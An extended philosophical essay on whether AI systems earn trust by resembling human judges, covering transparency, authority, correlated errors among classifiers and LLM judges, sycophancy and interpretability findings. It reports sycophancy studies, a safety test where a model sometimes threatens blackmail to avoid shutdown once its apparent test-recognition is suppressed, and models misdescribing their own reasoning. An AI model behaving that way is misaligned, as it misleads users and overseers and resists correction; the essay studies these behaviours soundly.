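A defender of the comparison can object that people demand more of machines than of one another. John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that many proposed transparency rules hold AI to a higher standard than is normal or necessary, because human reasoning is opaque too. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that this double standard is appropriate. Ross thinks both sides have chosen the wrong comparison, because we expect an ordinary person who makes an important decision to give reasons that make sense to most people, but we do not expect this of a specialist.

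We have good reason to doubt that people are transparent. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) notes that researchers are never fully aware of the background assumptions their work rests on. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to her, Peters (2024) adds that any conclusion drawn from observed cases might be wrong, even when no computer is involved. He suggests that requiring full transparency before we trust an AI system might be too demanding.

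The example of the two readers supports the opposite side. We know what kinds of mistakes people tend to make, so we can infer more from the same score about the radiologist than about the program. People usually cite her ability to explain herself instead, but her explanation might be inaccurate. Her bad habits also affect only her own patients, while a fault in one version of a program recurs wherever hospitals use that version.

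These considerations justify demanding more evidence about a machine, but that evidence need not be an explanation. Ross herself treats transparency as a stand-in for trustworthiness, which for a diagnostic tool depends on its accuracy, whether small changes disrupt it, and whether its data are broad and representative. An explanation of the program might have revealed its reliance on the mark, but a trial at a second hospital would have revealed it too.

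An explanation is harder to replace when the complaint is unfairness. Ross describes how a system without access to people's race might combine their postcode and university, and so in effect judge them by race. Comparing its decisions across groups can reveal the pattern, but an applicant refused a loan may also be entitled to know why.

### Can an AI system be an authority?

An epistemic authority is usually defined as a person whose testimony can inform us because they have superior knowledge or ability in some field. In "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can qualify if we revise this definition. He points out that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. As Bell summarises his account, an authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates.

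Bell objects that this makes a tree's rings an authority on its age, and so reduces authority to reliability. Hauswald could add the requirement that an authority be able to answer many questions across a field, which would exclude tree rings. But a large reference book would still qualify, so he might do better to accept the consequence and say that reliability is what should matter when we decide what to believe.

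Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against Hauswald, both about large language models. The first is that they are bullshit machines, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of producing speech without regard for its truth. The second is that nothing can be an authority if it cannot take responsibility or be held to account. Hauswald responds in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" The question is fair, because a pocket calculator has no regard for the truth either, and people are right to rely on its answers. Indifference to truth is a good reason to distrust a person, since someone who doesn't care about getting things right will often get them wrong, but how often a machine is wrong depends on how its makers built and tested it.

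Another objection is that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions, as Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?*. They allow such systems only a weak authority in certain contexts, according to the University of Zurich's *New Publication* notice about the article. On their view, a person who uses an AI system well forms a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority. That fits the Swedish trial, in which the record was that of radiologists and software working together, but it fits less well when the patient has only the software's answer.

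The requirement of understanding matters in practice. A doctor who understands why certain shadows indicate cancer can often tell when an image is too strange for her usual judgment to apply. A system without understanding may give no such warning. Hauswald can accept this and reply that it makes some systems less reliable than their scores suggest. Kerasidou and Kerasidou raise a related problem for medicine. They follow an account on which a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, and argue that medical AI uses a different method. If so, medical AI does not automatically inherit the authority of the doctors whose role it takes over.

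Boisseau (2026) argues against the whole analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They consider Boisseau's objections unsuccessful, and suggest that an AI system can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right about the analogy's purpose, a critic can defeat it only by showing that authority depends on a human trait that machines lack. Defenders, however, must say what authority does depend on, and if their answer is reliability alone, their argument does not need the comparison with human experts. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, also finds features of both instruments and experts in deep learning, the technique behind most opaque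 AI systems. He concludes that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on it are new, which suggests that comparing it to an instrument or an expert will not supply them.

### Depending on what nobody can hold to account

Mizrahi's point about responsibility is more central to Koskinen's work. She starts from the view, common among philosophers of science, that researchers must trust one another because no one can check everything a team does. In a later article, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of the members of research communities the ultimate foundation of much of our knowledge. This trust goes beyond reliance and is possible only between agents who can take responsibility for what they do. For example, a biologist trusts a statistician not to invent data, and can blame her if she does.

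Instruments used to fit into this picture without difficulty. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, scientists may rely on an instrument that they do not understand if some trustworthy person understands it and takes responsibility for it. Opaque AI systems break this arrangement, because nobody fully understands how they reach their results. The scientist then depends on something that she can neither check nor blame. Koskinen considers three responses:

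1. Philosophers could settle for the reliability of the system, or adopt a notion of trust that covers machines. She thinks this usually ignores the reasons why science needs trust between people.
2. They could treat the system as a kind of quasi-agent in research, although nobody can hold it responsible.
3. They could say that the scientist and the system form one extended agent, and that the human part takes responsibility for the whole, including a part she does not understand.

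She argues that all three responses conflict with how philosophers usually understand trust in science. The hybrid agent that Ferrario and his co-authors propose resembles the third response and has the same difficulty.

Responsibility is also central to *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025), which argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong. If the company behind a navigation program went bankrupt and nobody took responsibility for its directions any longer, a driver who had just seen them work all week would still have some reason to follow them. Responsibility without understanding may also add little. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the ten mathematical results they published in August 2026, but this helps a reader only if the staff were able to check the proofs.

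Accountability matters to belief mainly because it gives people a reason to be careful and a way to remove those who are not. Regular testing and the power to withdraw a program can serve some of the same purposes. *Caveat Usor* defends a kind of trust that fits such arrangements, in which users stop questioning a system's answers but remain ready to start again if signs of malfunction appear. These signs are hard to recognise. A patient may notice that her doctor is confused or in a hurry, but the program that relied on the mark would have given its wrong answers just as smoothly as its right ones.

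### Certifying an artificial expert

Since few laypeople could detect such a failure, Ross's proposal depends on institutions that can certify an AI system as they certify a doctor. Medical boards and universities award and withdraw credentials, which laypeople can use without understanding medicine. Ross admits that AI is harder to certify. We have learned to rely on professional institutions because they have succeeded over a long time, while AI has a "short and checkered past". Standards bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers have begun work on something similar, but it is too early to know which methods will prove trustworthy.

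Ross suggests that epochs might substitute for the missing years. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and systems complete many of them in a short time. But epochs are a poor substitute because each one repeats the same examples, whereas a profession sees new patients and discovers its mistakes over the years. More epochs might only have taught the mammogram program to rely more heavily on the mark.

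Examinations have a similar limit. A medical examination can cover only a small part of what a doctor will face, and it works because people who answer its questions correctly have generally gone on to treat patients well. That record reflects how humans learn. It does not automatically extend to a program with the same marks, because the program may have reached its answers in a way that does not carry over to patients. The institutions that let us ignore an expert's inner workings have therefore relied on candidates being human.

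A layperson can also take the agreement of many experts as a sign that they are right. Ross thinks there may be no better way to establish that an opaque model is trustworthy than to build several independent ones, with different designs and training data, and find that they reach the same decision. But the models' mistakes have to be independent too. If two hospitals both mark the images of their most worrying patients, two programs trained separately on those images could agree almost every time and fail together at a third hospital that doesn't mark its images.

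## Image classifiers and AI judges: what shared errors show

If two programs rely on the same hospital's mark, a patient would learn almost nothing from their agreement. A second opinion is more useful if the two sources tend to make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how much mistakes overlap between people and image classifiers (programs that name the object in a picture), and between language models. The results matter for the similarity argument because similar judges tend to be wrong about the same things.

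### Measuring shared errors

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from an older statistic called Cohen's kappa. Two judges, who may be people or programs, answer the same questions, and the researcher records only whether each answer was right. The judges agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Good judges often agree in this sense even if they have nothing in common, simply because each is usually right. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency, written κ, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

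κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the judges' errors overlap as much as chance would produce. If κ is 1, they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, and if it is negative, they tend to fail on different ones.

Judges who work in the same way should make the same errors, but shared errors don't prove that judges work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list. Estimates of κ can also be imprecise, because accurate judges make few errors to compare. If two judges are each right about 144 of 160 images, each additional mistake they happen to share raises κ by about 0.07. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) addresses this uncertainty.

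### What agreement is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why κ matters. Two judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets about 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, the second judge is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the first is, so both are right on about 64 questions and both are wrong on about 4. When they agree, their answer is right in about 64 cases out of 68, or 94 per cent.

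Suppose instead that κ is 0.25. Expected agreement is still 0.68, so observed agreement is 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.76. Since each judge is still right 80 times, both must be right 68 times and both wrong 8 times.

| | Unrelated errors (κ = 0) | Some shared errors (κ = 0.25) | Always err together (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| They disagree | 32 | 24 | 0 |
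| First judge's mistakes on which the second disagrees | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

If two judges always make the same mistakes, the second opinion adds no information. A patient gains nothing by asking a second doctor who always makes the same mistakes as the first.

Having different errors can make up for lower accuracy. If the second judge is right only 70 per cent of the time but her errors are unrelated to the first judge's, an answer they share is right with probability 0.90, slightly higher than with the 80 per cent judge whose κ is 0.25. She also disagrees with 14 of the first judge's mistakes instead of 12. However, she raises more false alarms, disagreeing with 24 of the first judge's right answers instead of 12.

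### People and image classifiers

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with ten people. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. All the classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but the main tests used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For the combined pictures, the shape counted as the right answer.

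On the pictures with mixed shapes and textures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates, κ was 0.71. The highest κ in the study, 0.79, was between two classifiers of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. The researchers concluded that people and classifiers very probably use different strategies, while the classifiers all use fairly similar ones.

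The low κ figures for people and classifiers are weaker evidence than they look, because a gap in accuracy limits how high κ can go. If one judge is right 18 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, exactly one of them must be right on at least 60 per cent of the questions. ResNet-50 and the average participant had roughly these accuracies on the mixed pictures, so κ between them could not have been much above 0.12. On line drawings the limit was about 0.05. In both tests, κ mostly reflects the classifier's much lower accuracy. The limit also applies to very accurate models. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its κ with people necessarily approaches 0.

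The comparison is fairer when people and classifiers are about equally accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, but they tended to fail on different pictures from the ones people got wrong. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, had the highest average κ with people, at 0.28. More accurate models made more human-like errors on five of the sets, including the sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve, where the models were more accurate than people.

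The 2021 study also examined why classifiers resemble one another. Two classifiers of different designs, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ between 0.56 and 0.74, depending on the set of pictures. Two classifiers of the same design trained on different pictures had a lower κ on every set, between 0.09 and 0.67. For these programs, shared origin (Foley's second ground) led to more shared mistakes than shared equipment did. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that programs trained on the same pictures find the same shortcuts, much as two programs might both learn to rely on a hospital's mark.

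Newer models have moved closer to people on some tasks. *LAION-C* (2025), a test for models trained on large collections of web images, found κ values between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together. There, κ was 0.49 between people and 0.47 between people and OpenAI's GPT-5. The most accurate model tested, SigLIP-B/16, was right 84 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for people, but its κ with people was 0.37.

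### Training classifiers on human judgments

Researchers have also tried to make classifiers more like people on purpose. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used a task in which someone sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most image models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. The training had three steps:

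1. The researchers adjusted one strong image model to match a large set of human odd-one-out choices. The choices covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a whole model safely.
2. This model then produced millions of imitation human choices for a million other pictures.
3. The researchers trained other image models on the imitation choices.

The researchers tested the retrained models on a new set of human choices. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original models picked the same one as the majority of people in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, and the retrained models did so in 66 to 69 per cent. Agreement among the participants was 62 per cent. A model can exceed this because the researchers scored it against the majority choice, which is less erratic than any one person's.

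The retrained models were also better at other tasks. They were more accurate in 32 of 40 comparisons at recognising a category from a single example, and their accuracy on photographs that tend to fool classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is the kind of evidence that BP2, Fricker's principle about shared properties, requires. If a program becomes more reliable once it groups things as people do, that way of grouping probably contributes to people's reliability too.

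The experiment does not show that the models now make human mistakes, because the only right answer in an odd-one-out choice is the one most people choose. But the training did make different kinds of models organise pictures in much more similar ways. Someone who consulted two such models might therefore get opinions that were more accurate but less independent.

### AI judges

The same problem arises when language models mark one another's answers, which developers have them do because human marking is slow and expensive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether a model's marks depend on how similar it is to the model it is marking.

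κ counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. CAPA, a modified version, keeps the formula but defines agreement as the chance that two models would pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. A model that gives option A 51 per cent and option B 49 per cent therefore counts as almost the same as a model with the figures reversed. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly.

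Nine models then judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each of the 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers showed each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges marked the other answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct solutions. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more similar to good judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65.

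In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

Shared errors are enough to explain much of this apparent favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it has learned, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a judge is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a model is right on 70 per cent, and the judge marks the model by checking whether their answers match. If their errors are unrelated, the model will score 62 per cent. If their errors are correlated, with a κ of 0.5, it will score 81 per cent, which is higher than either one's accuracy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found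 this sort of inflation in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked as mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and questions with four options, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

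More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The trend may have less worrying explanations than a common blind spot. Good models may miss only the trickiest questions, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both answer correctly will be recorded as sharing an error. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the trend. However, they tested only multiple-choice questions, and their results show a correlation, not a cause.

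They also found that when a small model that had already learned a task supplied the answers for training a larger one, the larger model tended to gain more if the two had made different errors before that training. The relation remained, but was much weaker, after the researchers accounted for the gap in accuracy between the models.

Two papers from 2026 calculate how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Under a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges count as about 3.6, and no number of judges counts as more than 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten real models counted as 3.51 independent judges, so even a unanimous verdict from them carries no more weight than that. Choosing judges from different model families did not solve the problem. On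 one set of questions, judges from the same family shared noticeably more errors than judges from different families, but the ten together still counted as only 3.36.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure, about 2.2 independent votes for a panel of nine. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference, and no way of weighting the votes could help, because the votes did not contain the missing information. This is a problem for Ross's proposal to test an opaque model by its agreement with independently built ones, since someone would also have to measure whether the models' errors differed.

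Shared judgments can also harm the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Human recruiters would presumably have turned down some of these applicants too, because they were unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models underrate for the same bad reason cannot get a fair assessment by applying elsewhere.

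### A second opinion from something unlike oneself

The similarity argument is about whether to trust another judge at all. Where BP2 applies, the properties that make me reliable are a reason to trust someone who shares them, but those properties are also likely to produce some of our errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. If I doubt my eyes and ask a friend, she will probably also say that the lines are unequal. A ruler gives the right answer because it doesn't depend on how long the lines look.

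The friend's eyesight is still a good reason to believe her about most lengths. Her similarity is a reason to trust her when she is the only source, but it makes her agreement weaker evidence for someone who has already looked. Zagzebski counts agreement among many people as a stronger reason if they are independent, but people who share faculties are less independent, even if they have never spoken to one another.

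For a radiologist who has already read an image, a program may be a better second reader than a colleague if it is as accurate as the colleague and its errors overlap less with hers. The Swedish mammography trial, in which a program largely replaced the second radiologist, is consistent with this. But the trial did not measure how much the errors overlapped, and the program may have helped in other ways, such as by sending the riskiest images to two radiologists.

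One reply is that unfamiliar errors are harder to foresee and catch. The radiologist knows what makes images difficult for her colleague, because the same things make them difficult for her. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that AI systems often fail in ways that people would not, and are often highly confident when wrong. The 0.94 chance in the illustration also assumes that each judge is right 80 per cent of the time on the questions being asked. The program's accuracy might fall below that at a new hospital, and the radiologist may not notice, because her own experience is not a guide to its errors.

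Suppose the program's accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin, while hers is still 80 per cent. When the two agree, she is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as if she had not consulted the program. The danger is in the disagreements, which will occur in about 50 of every 100 cases. She will be right in 40 of them. If she still believes that the program is as good as she is, and gives way in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right in 65 of the 100 cases, instead of the 80 she would get right alone or with a colleague who always agreed with her.

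The reply is therefore a reason to test a dissimilar judge on varied cases before relying on it, and to investigate disagreements rather than defer to it. In the illustration with unrelated errors, two readers who are each right 80 per cent of the time disagree on 32 of 100 images, including 16 of the first reader's 20 mistakes. A third reading or a biopsy could find those mistakes. If the two readers always made the same mistakes, checking their disagreements would find none of them.

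Familiar errors can also be hard to catch, because someone who shares an error usually doesn't see it as one. People know about the Müller-Lyer illusion because somebody measured the lines. The retrained image models of Muttenthaler and colleagues offer a partial remedy, because their uncertainty became more like human uncertainty. On the pictures from broadly different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. A user could expect such a model to be uncertain about pictures she would find hard, but it would give her no warning about pictures that people answer quickly and get wrong.

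## Language models: human training material, different faculties

Language models seem to fit the similarity argument better than any other machine people now consult. Their makers trained them on human writing, so they produce paragraphs that a person might have written, whereas a mammogram program produces a score. That writing includes many of the books, newspapers and encyclopedias that shaped their users' opinions, so Foley's ground of shared origin may seem to apply. Researchers have also found human-like patterns in these models' choices and internal organisation, so the ground of shared faculties might apply too.

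### Upbringing and training

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's settings to make the word the author wrote more likely. These steps repeat over an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the model learns to act as an assistant, partly from people's ratings of its answers.

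A child also learns a great deal from other people's words, but she learns many of them in the presence of the things they describe. If her brother tells her that the stove is cold, she can touch it. She also accepts or rejects what people tell her, and may notice when two of them disagree. Pretraining has no step in which the model checks a claim or decides whether to accept it. The right next word is whatever the author wrote, whether the author was reporting, joking, lying or writing a novel. A well-trained model can therefore continue an astronomy textbook or an astrology column equally well. It has learned what people write, which is not the same as forming opinions under their influence.

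Evidence from inside a model fits this description. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to list the words a model is disposed to use at a given moment, even if it never writes them. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, seemingly unaware of the risk, and added that the pain was gone. After pretraining alone, the words at that point were about the text itself, such as "pain" and "feels". According to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's summary of the research, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared while the fully trained model was still reading the message, but in the pretrained version only when it began to write a reply. The model seems to have acquired a consistent point of view mainly in post-training.

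Zagzebski's criticism of shared origin is also more serious for models than for people. In the earlier example, I was reliable because a group with 1,000 beliefs, only 600 of them true, had taught me a well-chosen 300. A model that learned from everything the group wrote would have learned the other 700 too, and a belief it repeated at random would be true only 60 per cent of the time. Real models do better because developers filter the training text and because careful writers tend to repeat the same true claims while mistakes vary. But then the model is reliable because of the filtering and this agreement among writers, not because it and I learned from the same culture.

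### Learning to please

Fricker allowed that I could trust a colleague about chemistry because the same good teaching had made us both reliable. A model may have processed our textbook, but we also had a teacher who corrected our mistakes. The closest equivalent for a model is post-training on human ratings. In a common version, people compare two answers to a question and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the model to write answers that this program scores highly. Unlike a chemistry teacher, who marks an answer against what she knows, a rater who doesn't know the answer can reward only what looks right to her or what she would like to hear.

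One result is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic across several tasks. In the data that developers use for this kind of training, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

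People flatter one another too, and a pupil may give the answer his teacher wants. But Foley's ground for trusting others concerns opinions they already hold when I meet them. If a model agrees with whatever opinion I mention, the opinion came from me, so the model's agreement cannot count as a second source.

Suppose, for example, that on yes-or-no questions I am right 70 per cent of the time, a model is right 80 per cent of the time when I ask it neutrally, and our errors are unrelated. We will agree on 62 questions out of 100, and our shared answer will be right on 56 of them, or 90 per cent. Now suppose that I state my view first, and the model switches to my answer in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. We will agree on 81 questions and be right on 63 of them, or 78 per cent. The model now corrects only 12 of my 30 mistakes, down from 24.

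Shared origin gives us some reason to trust language models, but less than it gives us to trust people. On matters that many people write about and mostly get right, such as the boiling point of water, a model's training is a reason to expect a correct answer. That reason is weaker on questions where people often write falsehoods, and weaker still when the user has revealed what she hopes to hear.

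### Predicting what people will choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the best-known attempt to build a model that behaves like a person. Binz and colleagues trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the results of 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language. The experiments included more than 60,000 participants, who made more than 10 million choices as they gambled on slot machines, learned categories, remembered items and made decisions under risk. The training adjusted added parameters, equal in number to 0.15 per cent of the original model's, so that the model gave the participants' choices a higher probability.

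Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on. On average, it gave the option a person actually chose a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models. These are geometric averages calculated from the reported log scores. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. It also did better than Llama on experiments that were not in its training data, including a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets and a set of logical reasoning problems, although its training included no logical reasoning.

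The researchers also let Centaur make its own choices from start to finish. In a gambling task it scored 54.1 points on average, and people scored 52.8. In another study, participants predicted the choices of either people or an artificial agent, and found people easier to predict. Centaur was also more accurate for people (64 per cent) than for the artificial agent (35 per cent). Its internal activity predicted brain scans of 94 people better than Llama's did, but with a second set of scans, of people reading sentences, the improvement was barely significant.

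Do these results show that Centaur has human faculties? A chess coach can predict a beginner's blunders without being liable to make them, and a program can predict choices by a route that people don't use. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best:

1. They removed the instructions and left only the description of what happened on each turn. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
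2. They replaced the instructions with an order to choose the option J every time. If Centaur had obeyed, its predictions would have been bad. It again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
3. They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two tasks.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. The first test alone wouldn't support that conclusion, because the rest of the text might reveal what the task was. The third test is harder to dismiss. But Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. People also really do tend to repeat choices, so a model that uses this cue has learned something true about them.

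Science (2025) reported other critics' complaints that Centaur lacks human limits, since it can recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model's behaviour becomes wildly implausible when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd, and that successfully predicting behaviour does not explain it. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating a match in behaviour as a sign that the model's mechanisms match the mind's.

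The point about memory matters most for trust. Short-term memory is one of the faculties named in the similarity argument, and its limits help to explain which problems a person gets wrong. If Centaur matches people's choices without those limits, it must match them in some other way, and I can't use my own experience of forgetting to judge when it will fail.

### A workspace inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it has faculties like ours. Gurnee and colleagues did this, starting from global workspace theory, an account of human awareness. According to the theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without our noticing, and we become aware of something when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many circuits can read. We can then describe it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

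A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activity there would alter the model's chances of using each word in its vocabulary, then or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts, to separate a general readiness to use a word from its role in one particular sentence. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word. They call these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a mathematical object that records such effects. They could then replace one word's pattern with another's in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and see what changed:

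1. The model silently chose a sport, and the pattern for "soccer" was active. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model reported that it had chosen rugby.
2. The model had to give the number of legs of the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.
3. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four fitted China.
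4. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then named the language as French, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when it had to continue the passage, it went on writing good Spanish.

The last result resembles the difference between deliberate and automatic behavior in people. Suppressing the most active patterns had a similar effect. The model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step problems dropped to almost nothing.

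Anthropic was studying its own product, but it invited outside comment. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the workings of language models, repeated some of the findings on another model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, consider the discovery a landmark. The two neuroscientists helped to develop workspace theory, so they have some interest in seeing it confirmed. They also list many differences between the model and the brain. The human workspace depends on signals that circulate through the brain, whereas a language model processes each word in a single pass. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while the J-space can hold about 25 active words, although these seem to express only about six distinct ideas. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Gurnee and colleagues do not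 claim to have found the brain's full workspace architecture in the model.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model shares something important with a human mind. Under BP2, Fricker's principle about shared properties, it would be a reason for trust only if having a workspace explained why people are reliable. A workspace explains part of their reliability, since people need to combine facts to solve a problem with several steps. But a workspace combines falsehoods just as well. When the researchers put in "ant", the model reasoned correctly about the wrong animal. People are reliable about everyday matters largely because their senses and memories usually give them correct information, and a model gets its information in other ways.

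The study also suggests a problem for the record-only view. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never does so, but patterns for the words "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes did threaten blackmail. A record of good behaviour in tests may therefore be a poor guide to other situations if a model can recognise a test, a problem that does not arise with an X-ray program.

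### How a model adds two numbers

Models can also describe methods that they do not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out that it ends in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

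People also give false accounts of their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache mention experiments on choice blindness, in which people choose one of two photographs of faces and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Many don't notice, and give reasons for a choice they never made. The model therefore differs from people, or at least from someone adding on paper, in its method rather than in its mistake about itself. Nobody could have discovered that method from the answer or the explanation, since both looked entirely human.

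We usually infer how people think from what they say, and the inference works because they share our biology and much of our schooling. Training makes a language model likely to produce human-like text whatever process it uses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person or model that uses the school method describes it 95 per cent of the time. A person who uses another method describes the school method 20 per cent of the time, but a model that uses another method does so 90 per cent of the time. If I start out 50 per cent confident that the school method was used, hearing it described should raise my confidence to 83 per cent for a person but only 51 per cent for a model.

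The same reasoning applies to Centaur's choices, because its developers trained it to make human choices more likely. Output that the training did not aim at can still be informative. Centaur's success with logical problems is better evidence than its success with the tasks it was trained on, although Llama was presumably trained on a lot of human writing about logic.

### Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

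Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often read it or a summary of it. If the text were an accurate record of the model's reasoning, a user could check it as she would check a colleague's.

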